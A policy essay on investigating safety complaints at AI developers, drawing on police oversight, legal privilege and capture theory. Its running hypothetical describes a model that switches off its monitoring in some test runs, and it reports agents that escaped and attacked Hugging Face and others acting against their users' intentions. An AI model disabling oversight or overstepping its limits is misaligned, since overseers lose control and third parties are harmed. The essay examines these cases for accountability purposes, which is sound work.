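A company can lose the privilege by disclosing what its lawyers told it. If it publishes the favourable part of their advice, a judge may require it, in fairness, to disclose the rest of their advice on the same subject. Musk made a related objection to the WilmerHale evidence, arguing that OpenAI had been selective about what it disclosed and what it kept privileged.

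Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes how OpenAI ran into this problem in a copyright case. The company had deleted training datasets made from pirated books, and at first said it did so because it was not using them. When the plaintiffs asked for evidence about that reason, OpenAI claimed its reasons were privileged. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had waived the privilege and ordered it to hand over its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) reports that the judge thought these communications might help show deliberate infringement. OpenAI said it would appeal.

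A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should write and explain as little as possible. An oral briefing leaves no report for an employee to leak or a plaintiff to demand, and no drafts that show where someone softened the criticism. A written report can also expose people who spoke in confidence, or lead someone it criticises to sue for defamation. If the company expects shareholders or customers to sue, its lawyers may be giving sound advice when they suggest an oral briefing, and they aren't necessarily hiding anything.

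But following that advice harms the public, and may harm the company too. Directors who only hear a briefing cannot go back to check a date or compare two witnesses' accounts, and their successors inherit only a conclusion. Investigators who write a report also have to set out each accusation beside the evidence, so they may notice that they have skipped one, a gap that is easier to pass over when speaking.

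If the developer in the engineer's case received only an oral briefing, it might tell the public that lawyers had found no conduct requiring the manager's dismissal. That could be true even if the manager had deliberately hidden the 12 runs and the company had preferred to give a warning. Users would still not know that the model sometimes switches off its monitoring.

### Keeping the facts separate from the legal advice

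A company can publish a detailed report of an investigation without releasing all the material behind it. In 2014 General Motors disclosed a report of more than 300 pages on why it had taken over a decade to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch. The law firm Jenner & Block had written it after interviewing more than 200 people. Plaintiffs then demanded the interview notes, arguing that General Motors had given up any right to keep them private. A federal judge ruled in 2015 that the notes remained privileged.

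The report described engineers and committees that had passed the problem around for years, and General Motors dismissed 15 employees. Some doubts remained after publication, because Jenner & Block had worked for the company before and its report largely cleared the most senior executives. But critics could argue about specific meetings and memos, which nobody could do with OpenAI's summary.

The retailer Target ran two separate investigations after hackers stole its customers' card details in 2013. One team of technical experts investigated the breach as an ordinary business matter, while a second worked for the company's lawyers. When banks sued, a judge let Target withhold most of the second team's work, partly because the banks could get the facts from the first team.

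A developer may not be able to keep its findings confidential by labeling everything privileged. After a data breach in 2019, Capital One had its lawyers commission a report, but a judge ordered the bank to hand it over because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. An AI developer would need to know why its model deleted a customer's files whether or not it expected to be sued. Its technical analysis may therefore get little protection, so the developer might as well plan to publish it.

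The developer in the engineer's case could follow Target's approach and appoint two teams before the investigation starts. The first would write a factual report for publication. They would report that the model switched off its monitoring in 12 of 200 runs, and quote the message about delaying the release. They would also identify who saw the result, who removed it from the draft and when, and how the manager explained the decision. The second team would read this report and privately advise the company on whether it had broken California law, how much a lawsuit might cost and whether to settle.

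The line between fact and law is sometimes unclear. California's exemption for honest statements depends on whether the manager's belief was reasonable, which is partly a legal question. The factual team can avoid most of the difficulty by reporting what the manager knew and wrote, and what testing experts thought of the decision, without stating whether it met the legal standard. Readers could still draw their own conclusions, including a plaintiff who could use the findings against the company.

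Separating the two therefore protects the legal advice, but publication still has drawbacks. Employees may also be less open with an investigator who plans to publish. The investigator can leave out names and paraphrase remarks, though this does little to hide who said what in a team of four. The company could publish less about who spoke and still publish everything about the test, which is the part that affects public safety.

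### From a finding to a penalty

Even a full and accurate report may have no consequences. Ba and colleagues analysed more than 25,000 allegations of police misconduct in New York, Chicago and Philadelphia over five years, and read more than 9,000 nonpublic investigation narratives from Philadelphia. They found that the departments almost never imposed serious discipline, even when investigators had verified the complaint. In some Philadelphia cases, the file recorded no penalty.

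Of the 69 civilian police oversight bodies that Ba and colleagues identified in the largest jurisdictions, 42 could subpoena evidence and 40 could recommend discipline, but only five could impose it: those in Rochester, Cleveland, Milwaukee, Detroit and St. Louis County. Elsewhere, someone else made that decision, usually the police department.

Police departments do not always follow outside advice. In *Behind the Blue Wall of Silence*, Hadley (2022) studied thousands of complaints and disciplinary decisions that New York City released in 2020. She found that the police department was extremely lenient towards all kinds of misconduct and disregarded outside investigators' recommendations. She also found large racial disparities in how it disciplined officers, so the discretion that let it spare some officers may also have let it treat others unfairly.

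ProPublica has reported that New York's police, who had the power to act on misconduct cases, threw out hundreds without looking at them. Better investigations would have made no difference in those cases.

A company could spend heavily on outside investigators and achieve less than it would by acting on what its own staff have already found. Suppose that investigators sustain 40 of 100 true complaints, and managers impose a serious penalty in five of those 40 cases. If better investigators sustained 80 complaints and managers punished the same share, the number of serious penalties would rise from five to ten. If the investigators stayed the same but managers imposed a serious penalty in half of the sustained cases, it would rise to 20.

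OpenAI's investigators also have to agree on the penalty with a manager, who may prefer a quiet warning for a talented colleague. The developer could reduce this risk by giving the decision to directors who had no part in the release. It could also require whoever rejects an investigator's recommendation to explain why in writing, so the board or an outside reviewer can see how often this happens and in whose cases.

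Discipline is only part of what should follow when a safety complaint is upheld. If the manager hid the 12 bad runs, the developer needs to correct the safety report, tell customers, find out why the release committee did not notice the gap, and decide whether the model should stay on the market. If the company only dismissed the manager, it would look strict but leave the public misinformed about the model's safety. If the inquiry found that the manager had made an honest mistake, the company might punish nobody but would still need to take all of these steps.

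Penalties can also fall on people who helped find the problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed members of its safety team who had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and the company answered with an internal memo and a public statement. The dismissals may have been justified, but outsiders have two conflicting accounts, both from people with a stake in the dispute.

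*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) argues that the episode shows AI laboratories alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's lawsuit against OpenAI has since slightly reduced that control. But colleagues who see such dismissals cannot wait for a lawsuit to learn whether it is safe to help with the next inquiry. A developer that dismisses someone who took part in a safety investigation should let an outsider check the reason.

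### Whether publicity or punishment changes behaviour

Publication might deter misconduct even if managers are lenient, because people dislike seeing their names in a public file. New York tested this in 2020 when it repealed section 50-a, which had kept police disciplinary records secret. In *This Is What Transparency Looks Like*, Nahra (2025) compared trends in misconduct by New York City's police before and after the repeal, looking for a break at that date. She concluded that the repeal had not reduced misconduct as its supporters had promised.

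The timing makes this result hard to interpret. The repeal came in June 2020, during the pandemic and the protests over George Floyd's murder, when police work and the public's willingness to complain were changing quickly. These changes could have hidden a small benefit. Still, officers in a department that rarely punished anyone had little to fear from the records except embarrassment.

ProPublica found reliability problems in the New York police department's public database of disciplinary records. Weeks later, the department restored more than 2,000 missing records but removed the case numbers, which made it harder for outsiders to track a case or notice if it disappeared again. A developer that publishes its safety findings should give each one a permanent number and keep a dated record of every change.

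Mikdash (2023) found that neither internal investigations nor sanctions affected police officers' use of force, but Jordan and Kim found that opening more full investigations in Chicago led to fewer new complaints. The results may differ because the studies measured different things. An officer might become more polite, and so draw fewer complaints, without using less force. The usual penalties may also be too light to deter anyone, which would fit what Ba and colleagues found in the three cities. Nobody can tell from these studies what a heavy and predictable penalty would do, because police departments have rarely imposed one.

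Deterrence may work better at an AI developer. An officer often has to decide within seconds, while frightened or angry, whether to use force. A manager who edits a safety report has days to weigh the chance that somebody will find the missing runs. But that manager will also know whether the company has ever punished anyone for a similar omission, so a single lenient decision about a senior person could make the rules much less of a deterrent.

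Lenience may also reduce the number of complaints. Ba and colleagues argue that people who think an oversight system is only for show will stop reporting misconduct. Investigators then have less evidence, and the system gets worse. They have not yet shown that people in the three cities report less for this reason. But some of the AI insiders AIWI interviewed already suspected that reporting would be useless, and a sustained complaint with no visible consequence would give them a reason to think so.

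### When the reviewer disagrees with the company

A company that publishes its findings and lets outsiders review them will sometimes have to publish a disagreement with the reviewers. Schiff and colleagues measured how a similar disagreement affects trust in the police in *Does Civilian Oversight Impact Police Legitimacy*, a survey experiment with 2,503 people. Having a police review board did not raise trust on average, and when the board disagreed with the chief, trust in the police fell by 0.35 to 0.41 points on the survey's scale.

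A chief executive could read this as an argument against outside review, because the company gains little trust on average when the reviewer agrees and loses some when the reviewer disagrees. The executive would also have good reason to choose a reviewer who rarely objects.

A reviewer who never disagrees gives outsiders no information about whether a company's findings are right. Suppose the findings are right in 80 of 100 cases. A careful reviewer agrees with 76 of the 80 correct findings and mistakenly agrees with six of the 20 wrong ones. When this reviewer agrees, the chance that the company is right rises from 80% to about 93%. When a reviewer who always agrees does so, the chance stays at 80%. The careful reviewer disagrees in the other 18 cases and is right in 14 of them.

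Some loss of trust after a disagreement is also reasonable. When a police chief and a review board reach opposite conclusions, the public learns that at least one of them is probably wrong. If the chief cleared a guilty officer, the public ought to trust the chief less. Schiff and colleagues usefully measured how trust responds to oversight, but a company could also raise trust by hiding its mistakes.

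The survey also measured reactions to individual cases, so it cannot show what would happen if people watched a reviewer for several years and saw the company accept some criticisms, reject others with good reasons and make fewer mistakes. Trust might recover, or each new disagreement might damage it further. Nobody has run a long-term study of this at an AI developer or, as far as the literature on police boards shows, anywhere else.

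How the company explains a decision may matter as much as the decision. In the surveys by Ba and colleagues, residents who saw overall rates of sustained complaints and discipline trusted the police less. Residents who read detailed accounts of how investigators handled particular complaints reacted more favourably than those who saw the rates. Low rates look like indifference, but a detailed account can show an investigator searching for a witness or explaining why the evidence was too weak.

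A developer should probably publish case histories as well as totals. But a company could mislead people by publishing its most diligent investigations and leaving out the careless ones, so an outsider should pick the cases, at random or by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every complaint about a released model. The company should publish the totals beside the case histories even if they make it look worse, because a few thorough investigations do not show how it handled the other complaints.

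Suppose that in the engineer's case the company concludes the manager made an honest mistake, but the outside reviewer thinks the message about delaying the release shows otherwise. The company could publish both opinions in full, with the message and the manager's explanation of it. It would also have to say what it was doing about the missing result, which the company and the reviewer could still agree on. Some readers would trust the company less afterwards, but they could see what the disagreement was about, and customers would know about the 12 runs whichever opinion was right.

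## Keeping a permanent review body independent

A permanent body has advantages over hiring a new outsider for each disputed complaint. Its members get to know the company's systems, notice when several complaints concern the same manager, and don't have to negotiate access every time. But they also meet the same executives year after year and may depend on them for money, information and reappointment, so the body can lose its independence without anyone intending it.

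### How independence wears away

Suppose the developer in the engineer's case sets up a board of three outsiders, and the chief executive decides every two years whom to reappoint. The board finds that the manager hid the 12 bad runs, and the chief executive then doesn't reappoint the member who pushed hardest for that finding. Nobody has threatened the other two, but they now know they may lose their seats if they criticize the company. One sign of this influence is that members who disagree with the company leave sooner than members who agree with it.

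A small budget can weaken a review body even if its members' opinions don't change. Investigators who cannot pursue every complaint will tend to drop those that take longest to investigate, which at an AI developer are probably the ones that require testing a model. Outsiders would see the body close a growing share of complaints without investigating them, or hand more of them back to the company.

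Investigators who used to work for the developer may trust their former colleagues too readily, and those who hope to work there have a reason not to annoy it. The review body can publish how many of its staff came from the developer and how many went to work there within two years of leaving the body. It can also check whether the developer's former employees uphold fewer complaints than other investigators do in similar cases.

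If the body cannot search the company's records itself, it has to ask for them, and it may soften its findings so that the company keeps providing them. Slower responses after a critical report are a warning sign. A year without refusals could mean that the company is cooperative or that the body has stopped asking for records the company might refuse to provide.

Reviewers can also get used to the problems they review. A model switching off its monitoring may alarm them the first time and seem normal by the tenth. The body could test for this by giving newcomers some of its recent cases, with the names and outcomes removed. If the newcomers regularly reach harsher conclusions than the members did, the members' standards may have slipped.

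None of these signs proves capture on its own. A company that behaves better will also have fewer findings against it, and a member may leave early because of illness or a better job.

### Capture theory and the Queensland police

Capture theory was first used to explain why government regulators come to serve the industries they regulate. *Civilian oversight of police* (Prenzler, 2000) applies it to police oversight in the Australian state of Queensland. In 1989, an inquiry led by Tony Fitzgerald found that Queensland politicians had protected corrupt police officers by letting the police investigate themselves. The state created a Criminal Justice Commission, which could compel evidence and hold public hearings, and had to investigate every complaint of police misconduct.

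Prenzler examined reports on major issues involving the commission and the police. He found that the commission sometimes enforced rules zealously but was generally reluctant to enforce them or give the police directions. Its structure exposed it to capture because it helped to manage the police, ran joint operations with them against organised crime, and relied on police officers on temporary loan.

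The evidence did not confirm direct capture, but audits showed that police involvement in investigations and discipline contributed to many complaints dropping out along the way. Prenzler thought the commission's weakness might also come from a policy of appeasing the police, an overly legalistic culture and poor quality control.

Overwork was another cause. Prenzler and Ransley (2025) recount in *Review of the Crime and Corruption Commission's activities* that the commission received 1,918 complaints in its early days, almost 150 for each of the roughly 13 investigators it reportedly had on duty. The commission asked for discretion over which complaints to investigate instead of adequately staffing its complaints section, and in 1992 Queensland removed the word "all" from the commission's legal duty to investigate.

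By 1994 the commission was sending 64% of public complaints to the police and investigating only 18% itself, mostly with seconded officers. In 2002–03 the second version of the commission finished 155 investigations, equal to about 5% of the complaints it received. In 2023–24 the third version, with 366 staff and a budget of A$75.6 million, finished 46 investigations, equal to 0.9%. These figures do not measure police oversight alone, because they cover the whole public sector and the staff also fight organised crime. Still, the commission's role changed as it went from investigating nearly every complaint to investigating about one in a hundred.

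The early results suggest that independence helped. The share of investigated complaints that investigators upheld rose from about 14% before the Fitzgerald inquiry to an average of 27% in the first four years of the new system. But in 2009 the commission reported that police had failed to act on earlier complaints it had referred to them about privileges for prison informants, which let the problem grow.

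In 2022 the state asked a new inquiry, the Commission of Inquiry relating to the Crime and Corruption Commission (2022), to examine the use of seconded officers. Prenzler and Ransley report that the inquiry, which Fitzgerald helped lead, found a possible conflict of loyalties and a risk of "institutional capture", and recommended that mostly civilians do the anti-corruption work.

Prenzler has argued for independent investigation for years, and in *Queensland's New Crime and Corruption Commission* he called the third version of the commission, created in 2014, "a serious backward step". His numbers show that the commission came to depend on the police for most of its work, but they do not establish that the police had captured it. They cannot show how much of its weakness came from loyalty to the police and how much from overload, though either would have disappointed a complainant in the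 same way.

Northern Ireland's experience suggests that a review body can employ former insiders and still do its job. Its Police Ombudsman directly investigates almost every complaint against the police. *Reconciling stakeholder interests in police complaints and discipline systems* (Prenzler, Mihinjac and Porter, 2013) reports that a 2011 inspection found that about 41% of the Ombudsman's investigators had police backgrounds. The inspectors thought this was slightly too high for public confidence and found that some investigations of old cases might have been partly compromised, but they were satisfied with the safeguards for current work.

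Over ten years, an average of 59% of complainants in Northern Ireland were satisfied overall, although only 41% were satisfied with the outcome. In 24 of 26 surveys of police-dominated systems, a large majority of complainants were dissatisfied. Northern Ireland is only one case, and satisfaction does not show that the findings were right. Still, the case suggests that an AI review body could employ some of the developer's former staff, and it may need to in order to have people who understand the tests.

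### How a backlog defeats a formally independent body

American cities provide better figures on money and workload. *The Impact of Civilian Investigative Agency Resources* (Fairley, 2024) uses data from 16 civilian agencies that investigate police misconduct, mostly for 2016 to 2020. Fairley used to run Chicago's agency, so she knows the problem well but may be sympathetic to requests for bigger budgets.

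| Measure | Typical agency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Budget as a share of the police budget | 0.58% (average) | 0.15% in Long Beach to 1.37% in San Francisco |
| Police employees per agency employee | 215 (average) | 65 in San Francisco to 483 in Long Beach |
| Investigations closed per budgeted employee each year | 16.5 (median) | About 6 in Atlanta to 24 in Albuquerque |
| Investigations closed for each one opened | Below 1 in six of ten agencies | 0.77 in Albuquerque to 1.26 in Washington, D.C. |

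At Albuquerque's ratio, an agency that opens 100 investigations a year closes 77 and leaves 23 unfinished. After four years it has a backlog of 92, which would take its staff more than 14 months to clear even if no new complaints arrived. Albuquerque's staff closed more cases per person than those of almost any other agency in the study, but there were too few of them.

A police department can weaken an investigation by supplying records slowly, even if it never refuses a request. Under Florida law, a department generally cannot discipline an officer if the investigation takes more than 180 days, so delay can end a case before anyone decides it. A department that takes 60 days to find the records uses up a third of that time. Fairley found that slow access to police records was the most common cause of delay after staff shortages, and that only a handful of the agencies could search the records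 directly.

Agencies with firm legal deadlines seemed more likely to keep up with their caseloads, though Fairley had too few agencies to draw a statistical conclusion. A deadline can also encourage an agency to close cases it has not properly investigated. Long Beach had the lowest budget relative to its police and the most police per agency employee, yet it closed 115 investigations for every 100 it opened. Fairley's figures combine full investigations with cases closed early, so the ratio cannot show whether Long Beach investigated efficiently or just closed files quickly.

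A guaranteed minimum budget gives a review body only limited protection. Chicago's ordinance entitles the city's police oversight agency to at least 1% of the police budget, but the calculation excludes grants, so the agency received about 0.75% of the full budget. Officials there and elsewhere tended to treat the minimum as a maximum. The agency's pending cases rose from 1,017 in 2017 to 1,835 in 2020, although it was created partly to clear its predecessor's backlog.

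A review body also has to be able to use its funding to hire staff. On average, more than 20% of the posts in Chicago's agency were vacant, and hiring somebody could take a year. Some agencies had to return money they couldn't spend, which made it harder to ask for more the next year. Queensland's commission also had trouble spending its money, using only A$17 million of its A$20 million in 1991–92.

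If a review body at an AI developer takes nine months to decide a complaint, the company may already have replaced the model, and an executive can say that the problem no longer affects anyone. The body should therefore report how old its open complaints are and how many concern a model still in use. It should also count full investigations separately from complaints it closed early.

### OpenAI's two committees

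OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than most police oversight bodies. It began as an advisory group that included Altman, but in September 2024 he left and the committee gained the authority to delay releases, according to Fortune (2024). Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair and was leading a panel of four a year later, according to Fortune (2025). The committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the for-profit company, and the committee's members come from the Foundation's board.

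The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed when it restructured, sets out the committee's current powers. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit. Its chair cannot sit on the for-profit company's board but can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority.

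The for-profit company also has to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, including access to AI models. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This gives the Foundation more secure support than a police oversight agency that has to ask the city council for money every year. But most of the Foundation's directors are also directors of the for-profit company. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the 11 sit on the nonprofit board alone. Two is the minimum under the agreements with California and Delaware, and they must include the committee's chair, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

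The second of the two is Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation appointed to its board and to the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He is keeping a post as a technical adviser to the US government, where he will take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations. Capture theory warns about ties like his past employment at OpenAI. But he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and a company looking for a compliant reviewer would probably have chosen someone else.

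Christiano also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. The committee's work is difficult to verify. In May 2026, Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, welcomed this but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. The coalition found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time, had its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee, before the attack on Hugging Face, about the agents' earlier escapes.

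The memorandum requires the for-profit company to report publicly every year on its progress towards OpenAI's mission, but it does not require the committee to publish anything. If the committee published a short annual list of the releases it reviewed, the changes it required and the requests the company refused, outsiders could look for several of the signs of capture.

The engineer's complaint could also leave the committee judging a decision it had taken part in, because it may have reviewed the release without seeing the 12 bad runs. Its members might be angry that someone had misled them, or embarrassed that they had not asked about the missing runs. The chair's right to see what the for-profit board sees would probably not have helped, because a result that somebody removed from the draft report was unlikely to reach the board either.

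OpenAI's audit committee, which may receive serious misconduct complaints, belongs to the for-profit company. Under the memorandum, only independent directors may sit on it, and the for-profit board decides who is independent. Much less is public about it than about the safety committee. In May, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman that it understood the board had created an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including him, but had disclosed no details. It asked for a briefing and the audit committee's records. In September, Not For Private Gain still found no public confirmation of who sat on the audit committee.

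The choice between the two committees could also affect what directors may consider. In safety and security matters, the for-profit board must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI has not publicly defined which matters those are. If someone classified the engineer's complaint as one about ordinary misconduct, the audit committee might feel free to weigh the effect on the share price.

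### Anthropic's officer and trustees

Anthropic gives complaints about its Responsible Scaling Policy to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The 2024 version of the policy had the officer investigate reported violations, document the response and regularly tell the board about substantial cases and overall trends. The officer can reach the people and records involved faster than an outside board could, but is not independent, because the company employs the officer and could replace them. Anthropic publishes no regular figures on these complaints.

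The Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from management. In 2023, Anthropic described it as having five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. They can appoint and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change these arrangements without the trustees' consent. This description predates Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026.

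Letting trustees choose their successors keeps appointments away from the chief executive, which removes one way for the company to capture the body. But trustees can still grow used to the company's way of thinking, and they may choose successors who share it. One-year terms can also make trustees cautious, even though the other trustees decide on renewal. A trustee who owns no shares may still value the position's fee or prestige.

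The Trust's main power, appointing directors, is also poorly suited to dealing with individual complaints, because it doesn't involve examining evidence such as test logs. If the officer dismissed the engineer's complaint, the trustees could eventually replace directors who had tolerated this, but they would first have to hear about the complaint. A rule that sent them every complaint about the officer, the president or a director would give them something specific to act on.

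### Outside evaluators who refuse payment

METR took no fee for investigating OpenAI, so OpenAI could not threaten to stop paying it. OpenAI could still decline to invite METR back, which matters because an organisation that studies unreleased models has little to study without access to them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep, secure access to companies' private information, but deeper access also gives a developer more to take away.

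Outside auditors' access can also depend on a few sympathetic people inside the company. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote to its Safety and Security Committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three say they believe they stayed within their mandates when dealing with outsiders, but theirs is only one side of the dispute.

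OpenAI did not cut METR off, and included it in November's agreements with outside assessors. The researchers' worry was still reasonable, because only OpenAI's own promises obliged it to keep working with METR.

A developer could reduce this dependence by promising several years of access before it knows what the evaluator will find. It could agree to end the arrangement early only for stated reasons, such as a security breach, and to let the evaluator publish the reason. The developer could still withdraw access, but outsiders would notice.

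Evaluators that refuse fees still need funding. Donations avoid a direct tie to the developer, but donors may own shares in AI companies or have strong views about them. An evaluator should disclose its large donors for the same reason it would disclose a fee.

### Who should choose and pay the reviewers

| Model | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | Quick to arrange, and the developer can pick people who know its systems | Reviewers who want more work have a reason to be lenient |
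| Developers pay into a shared fund | No single developer can stop a reviewer's pay | The industry may control the fund or keep it small |
| A public body chooses and pays | It can have legal power to demand evidence, and answers to the public | Politicians can cut its budget or powers, and it may struggle to hire experts |
| Someone assigns reviewers at random from an approved list | A harsh finding does not reduce a reviewer's chance of the next job | The list may be short, and the reviewer may lack the right expertise |

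Random assignment takes the choice of reviewer away from the developer, so the developer, a shared fund or a government could pay for the review. Suppose five firms offer annual safety reviews for $1 million each. If developers choose the reviewer, a firm that upholds an embarrassing complaint may lose that client's $1 million every year. If an outsider draws the name at random, the firm has a one in five chance of getting the next job, whatever it found last time. A developer that could strike two names from the list would regain some influence.

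An experiment published in 2013 tested this idea with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally chose and paid their own auditors. For about half of the plants in the study, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues arranged for auditors to be assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and for some of their readings to be checked by repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

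This is the strongest evidence for changing how reviewers get their work, but the researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much random assignment achieved by itself. A second inspector can also remeasure smoke from a chimney fairly cheaply, while checking whether a manager honestly thought a test unreliable is harder. An AI reviewer who knows that nobody can easily recheck the work has less reason to be careful.

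Developers who pay into a shared fund must not be able to bargain the amount down after a critical report. Congress used this approach in 2002, when it created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and funded it mainly through a compulsory fee on the listed companies. A fee for safety complaints could rise with the number and difficulty of open cases, because a fixed share of revenue might become a ceiling, as the 1% minimum did in Chicago.

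Public funding also has risks. Nashville's voters created a civilian board with power to investigate the police, but in 2023 Tennessee's legislature limited such boards to reviewing police investigations, referring complaints and making recommendations. Prenzler and Ransley think Queensland's commission came to serve governments' agendas as well as the interests of the police. A government that buys AI for its armed forces, or wants its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, may not want a review body to delay a release.

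The choice of review model matters less if the developer still decides what the reviewer can see. Even a randomly chosen firm, paid generously from a shared fund, would learn nothing about the 12 bad runs if the developer gave it only the finished safety report. A contract can require access, but the developer may break it and accept the consequences. Only a public body with legal powers can compel access, but those powers don't ensure that it will investigate complaints itself. Queensland's commission had them when it was sending most complaints back to the police.

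## A proposed standard, its weak points and three worked complaints

A developer could decide who investigates whom, and on what terms, before anyone complains, for example by adopting a written standard with three levels. The company's own staff would handle most complaints, and outsiders would have a larger role when the accused are more powerful or the possible harm is more severe.

### Three levels of investigation

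| Level | The complaint accuses | The harm could be | Who investigates | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff below the executives | Limited, and the company could undo it | Compliance staff with no tie to the subject | An outsider reinvestigates a random sample of rejected complaints |
| 2 | An executive or a few directors | Serious injury, or heavy losses for a customer | At least two directors with no tie to the subject, advised by their own law firm | An outside technical reviewer sees all the original evidence |
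| 3 | Most of the board, or the company as a whole | Catastrophic, or serious and already suffered outside the company | Outside investigators with guaranteed access | The investigators publish their own findings |

If the accused and the harm would put a complaint at different levels, the higher level applies. A complaint that a junior researcher disabled a model's safeguards against helping to build biological weapons would go to level 3, even though the researcher has no power over anybody. "Catastrophic" can have the same meaning as in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

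Company staff have reasons to assign a complaint a low level, so an outside checker should confirm their choice within a few days. The checker would be drawn at random from an approved list, serve a fixed term, and be paid from a fund that the developer cannot cut. The checker could move a complaint up a level at any time.

The boundaries between the levels rest on judgment alone, since nobody has compared alternatives. There are too few outside investigators to handle every complaint, though sending them everything would be simpler. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. If a full investigation of each took three people two months, the 44 would occupy 22 people for a year. METR proposes deep investigations only for the most serious incidents.

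Six rules apply at every level:

- The developer has to prove that the investigator is independent.
- Someone other than the subject sets the scope.
- The investigator writes a report.
- The report describes any redactions.
- An outsider can reopen the case.
- Management must answer the findings by a deadline.

### Proving independence when everyone owns shares

Delaware law already makes companies prove that their committees are independent, and Oracle's committee failed partly because of ties that the company had not looked for. Committees also recommended dismissal less often in states where courts checked them more strictly, which is indirect statistical support for this burden of proof. To meet it, a developer would list the investigator's ties before work starts and explain why none could affect the finding.

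The obvious difficulty is that few experts have no ties to developers. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI experts own shares in the developers, and that excluding them all could leave too few auditors. They would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the audited company, and let others take part if they disclose what they own. Someone who had recently left a developer could work on a narrow technical question but not lead the audit.

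The objection holds for technical experts, but not for the person who decides whether a manager lied, who could be an outsider such as a retired judge. The judge could become a front for a conflicted expert who does the actual investigating. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that financial audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings, and an investigator could sign their findings too.

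The objection also holds for index funds. An investigator with $800,000 of retirement savings in a broad fund that holds 2% of its assets in the developer's shares has $16,000 at stake. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the investigator $1,600, which is too little to worry about. A rule against holding such funds would exclude most professionals with a pension.

An outside firm may depend too heavily on one developer's fees. Auditors in other industries often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their annual fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that these limits are too low for frontier AI because there are so few developers. A firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get about 17% of its revenue from each, which exceeds both limits. It would need other kinds of work, or the standard would need a higher limit.

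A conflict of interest from previous work on the same model is easier to overlook than a financial one. METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, according to its *Updates* page. The following month, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which METR then investigated. The conflict was small here because another model did most of the damage and nobody had asked METR whether Sol should have been released. An investigator who had to answer that question about a model they had evaluated would be judging their own evaluation.

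METR has also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, and tested the monitoring systems at both companies. For the next few years, the best technical investigators for a large developer will often have worked with it before. A developer could pair such a group with one that has never evaluated the model, but disclosing the earlier work may sometimes be the only remedy.

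### Setting the scope, including in an emergency

At level 1, the compliance team would propose a scope and the checker would approve it. At level 2, the unconflicted directors would set the scope, and at level 3, the outside investigators would. This rule rests on a single well-documented case, in which OpenAI's terms kept outsiders from asking how its staff had responded to warnings about the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

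Developers can fairly object that an investigator with no limits could turn one complaint into a search of the whole company. Arnold and Llerena would limit each investigation by their proposed federal agency to the incident in question, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry as they learn more, because a narrow scope can hide the important risks even when a company honours its commitment on paper. An investigator could follow any lead that bears on the complaint and explain each extension in the report. A complaint about one missing test could then lead to a review of other tests in the same safety report, but not of the company's hiring practices.

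A developer whose agents are attacking another company cannot wait for someone to check an investigator's shareholdings before it starts investigating. OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and any further delay would have given the agents more time. The objection about delay is therefore correct for the first days, when the company has to investigate itself.

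The standard can still limit what the company does in those days. Staff could stop the agents, question engineers and fix the weakness at once, as long as they copied the logs and models before changing them and recorded anything they could not save. But they could not decide who was to blame. After 14 days, a limit based only on judgment, they would hand the investigation to whoever the standard requires.

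### Written reports, secrets and redactions

The case for a written report rests on two examples. The lawyers who reviewed Altman's dismissal reportedly gave only oral briefings, which left little for outsiders to check. General Motors published a detailed report and still kept its lawyers' interview notes private.

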